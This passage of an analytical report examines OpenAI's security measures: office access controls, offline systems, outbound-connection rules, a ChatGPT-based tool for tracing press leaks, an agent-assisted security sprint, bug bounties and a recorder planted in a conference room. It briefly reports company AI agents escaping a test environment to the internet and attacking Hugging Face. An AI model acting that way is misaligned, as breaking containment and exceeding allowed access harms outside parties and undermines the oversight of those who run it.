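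**Fingerprint access** is the measure most likely to have made a difference. A fingerprint is harder to lend than a badge, and a fingerprint reader can record who opened a door and when. A reader at the executives' conference room would have kept an unauthorised engineer out or recorded his entry, unless he walked in behind a colleague. The published evidence about Alfozan's movements on the day of the alleged installation comes from cameras elsewhere in the offices, which suggests the room had no reader.

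Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on where OpenAI installed the fingerprint readers. McKay mentions certain office areas, SiliconANGLE mentions sensitive laboratories, and Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, places them around the offices generally. If OpenAI installed them only in laboratories, the room where executives discussed research results was less well protected than the places where researchers worked.

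**Offline computers** are a strong defence for model weights and important algorithms, because remote hackers can't log in to a machine with no internet connection. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI kept only some of its systems offline. Wilkins writes as if the company's computers in general were offline, which can't be right, because staff did most of their daily work on Slack. The recorder didn't need any of these computers, because it had its own memory card, which a person could carry out in a pocket.

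**Denying connections by default** means that an internal system can't make an outside connection unless somebody has approved it. Many companies block only destinations they know to be dangerous. OpenAI's stricter rule should stop a malicious program from sending out a file it has copied.

Later events show that this rule either did not cover everything or did not always work. In May 2026, malware on two employees' computers stole credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. In July, the company's own agents reached the internet from a test environment. The agents' escape was a containment failure rather than a theft by spies, but restrictions on outgoing connections defend against both.

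The rule would have made little difference to the recorder. At most, it could have interfered with live listening over the office network, but small boards like this can create their own wireless network that a nearby phone can join.

The Financial Times reported **stricter vetting** at OpenAI in the same month that Alfozan joined the company. It is unclear whether he went through the new checks. If he did, they would have shown an engineer who had settled in the United States long before. A check at hiring also can't detect a plan that someone makes a year later, and the earliest alleged preparations date from August 2026.

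### Whether the tightening answered the warnings

SiliconANGLE reports that the new rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. That weakens Will DePue's claim that AI leaders can't give up speed for security.

A spokesperson told the Financial Times that OpenAI was investing heavily in security "as we seek to lead the industry", and the company insisted that it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI did not present the changes as a response to its staff. Wilkins suspected other motives. OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense about a month earlier, and Meta was trying to hire its researchers away with very large bonuses.

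These explanations can all be partly true. Tenting limits how much a researcher could take to Meta or a spy could pass to the Chinese government. A defence contract gives a company a reason to tighten security, but it cannot explain changes that began a year before the signing.

The dates fit a slow response better than a refusal to respond. Reuters' sources said the first warnings came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and OpenAI began tightening security in the summer of 2024, at least a year and a half later. By then Aschenbrenner had lost his job, William Saunders had resigned and the forum intrusion had become public. Management eventually adopted much of what its critics wanted, but this does not show that it took their warnings seriously at the time.

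### Tracing leaks to the press

OpenAI also reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to look for employees who talked to journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 report by The Information, which was based on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appeared, the security team gave the text to the tool, which could search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and e-mails. The tool flagged files or channels containing the published information and showed who had access to them.

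Leak-tracing works best in a company that already compartmentalises its information, and worst on the kind of widely shared material that Reuters' sources described. If a newspaper prints a launch date that appears in one document, investigators can work from a list of the twelve people who could open it, but a list of 2,000 is nearly useless.

The search is also poorly suited to catching spies, because it starts from a published article and a foreign government that obtained OpenAI's plans would not publish them. A recording of a spoken conversation may not match any document either. The search is most likely to list people who talk to reporters, including anyone who tells them that security is weak.

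The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The report relies on a single anonymous source and there is no known result, so it is modest evidence that OpenAI was working on confidentiality by early 2026 and no evidence that the work succeeded. A tool that can read everyone's messages is also a valuable target, because an intruder who took it over could use it to find secrets instead of searching by hand.

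### The August 2026 sprint

OpenAI's largest known security effort before the recorder's discovery came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to security infrastructure, according to one source in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that 25 percent of its "product engineers" had taken part in its previous security sprint, a short period in which staff drop other work to find and fix weaknesses.

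Production engineers usually keep a company's live systems running, while product engineers build what its customers use. Both descriptions give the same share, which suggests that they refer to the same event. OpenAI's term is more likely to be right because Sottiaux is in charge of products. The difference between "moved" and "taken part" may matter more, because engineers who join a sprint go back to their old jobs afterwards.

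OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes what was probably the same sprint. The company declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people to examine over 100 service areas. The work took priority over "everything except critical business operations". AI agents looked for flaws, tried to reproduce them on working copies of the software, and wrote the fixes.

Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, while colleagues were still listing the company's systems and gathering existing reports of flaws into one place. At least some of the 53 were therefore probably known problems that nobody had yet dealt with, which would support the employees who told the Times that OpenAI acted too slowly.

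At the start, staff often had to work out which team was responsible for a flawed system before anyone could repair it. By the end, teams accepted 90.6 percent of the problems that the agents assigned to them. OpenAI also found that some fixes its engineers had approved were not yet running on all its machines, which can leave a flaw open to attackers even after the company counts it as fixed.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these difficulties, which makes its account more believable. The success figures are harder to interpret. The company reversed only 0.53 percent of the fixes, which suggests they rarely broke anything, but a fix can break nothing and still leave part of the flaw in place. The agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the suspected flaws on running software. Some of the rest were false alarms, and others may have been real flaws that the agents could not test properly.

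OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the urgency in a blog post that August, *The Defender’s Window*. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He said OpenAI was using AI to check new code, sort almost all initial security alerts and search for routes an attacker might take. It was also investing in basic controls, including giving each account only the access it needs, known as least privilege.

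Worried staff had wanted something close to least privilege for the monorepo. By August 2026 OpenAI's president had publicly committed to the principle, though he did not say how far the company had applied it to its own code.

An attack seems to have brought about in weeks the security changes that years of complaints had not. OpenAI could answer that the danger had also changed. Moving a quarter of its product engineers to security would have been a strange decision in 2022, when AI agents could not yet combine several obscure flaws into a working attack. That is a good reason not to have held such a sprint years earlier, but it does little to justify broad access to code, which a dishonest employee could have abused without help from AI.

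Brockman's plan was almost entirely about software, and he did not mention meeting rooms or employees who might turn against the company. About a month after the sprint, somebody plugged a recorder into a television in one of OpenAI's conference rooms.

### The November announcements

On November 2, 2026, almost three weeks after the public learned of the recorder, OpenAI announced another sprint. Researchers from Cathedral Systems would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. OpenAI gave no starting date. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said OpenAI was "setting an important example", but his praise is weak evidence because Cathedral is a business partner.

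Reuters published the former employees' criticism the next day. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so OpenAI may have known that the article was coming and timed its announcement accordingly. But it had already held one sprint, and it would have needed more time than that to arrange a partnership with an outside firm, so the timing is more a reason to doubt the publicity than the plan itself.

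At the same time, OpenAI increased what it pays outsiders who report flaws. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the service for developers can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The basic maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, as it has been since March 2025, and only bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers can raise it to $172,000.

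The larger ordinary rewards probably matter more than the maximum, which few researchers will receive. They give skilled people a better reason to spend a week on OpenAI's systems and report what they find instead of selling it. OpenAI also promised to raise rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days to the new amounts. Hacktron had received its $6,500 on September 1, about a month too early to qualify.

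Neither the sprint nor the bounty deals with someone who is already inside the building. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in a document for governments that might work with it, which listed physical security and insider threats among the areas where it would keep investing. The company may have done more in these areas than it has announced, since a company would rarely announce a new lock or a rule about searching meeting rooms, and describing such measures could help the next intruder.

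### Whether finding the recorder shows the programme working

Elana Widmann, OpenAI's spokesperson, told Reuters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". This is a reasonable argument in the case of the recorder. Staff looked behind the television, which many companies would never have done, and found the device about two days after it was apparently installed. They had a suspect within another week.

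However, the device had been in place for about two days, and a single hour-long meeting can be enough to expose a secret. If the audio files that prosecutors say they found do cover all of September, the programme missed most of the eavesdropping.

OpenAI's response was better than its preventive measures. It considered the room sensitive enough to restrict who could book it, but installed a camera there only after the discovery. Once staff knew what they were looking for, they acted quickly and did not reveal their suspicions to the suspect.

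How OpenAI found the recorder matters more for Widmann's argument than how soon. If a guard found it during a routine search for listening devices, OpenAI had a working defence against this threat, and the two days may just have been the gap between searches. If an assistant found it while trying to fix the television, the company was lucky, and a slightly better hidden recorder might have kept running for months.
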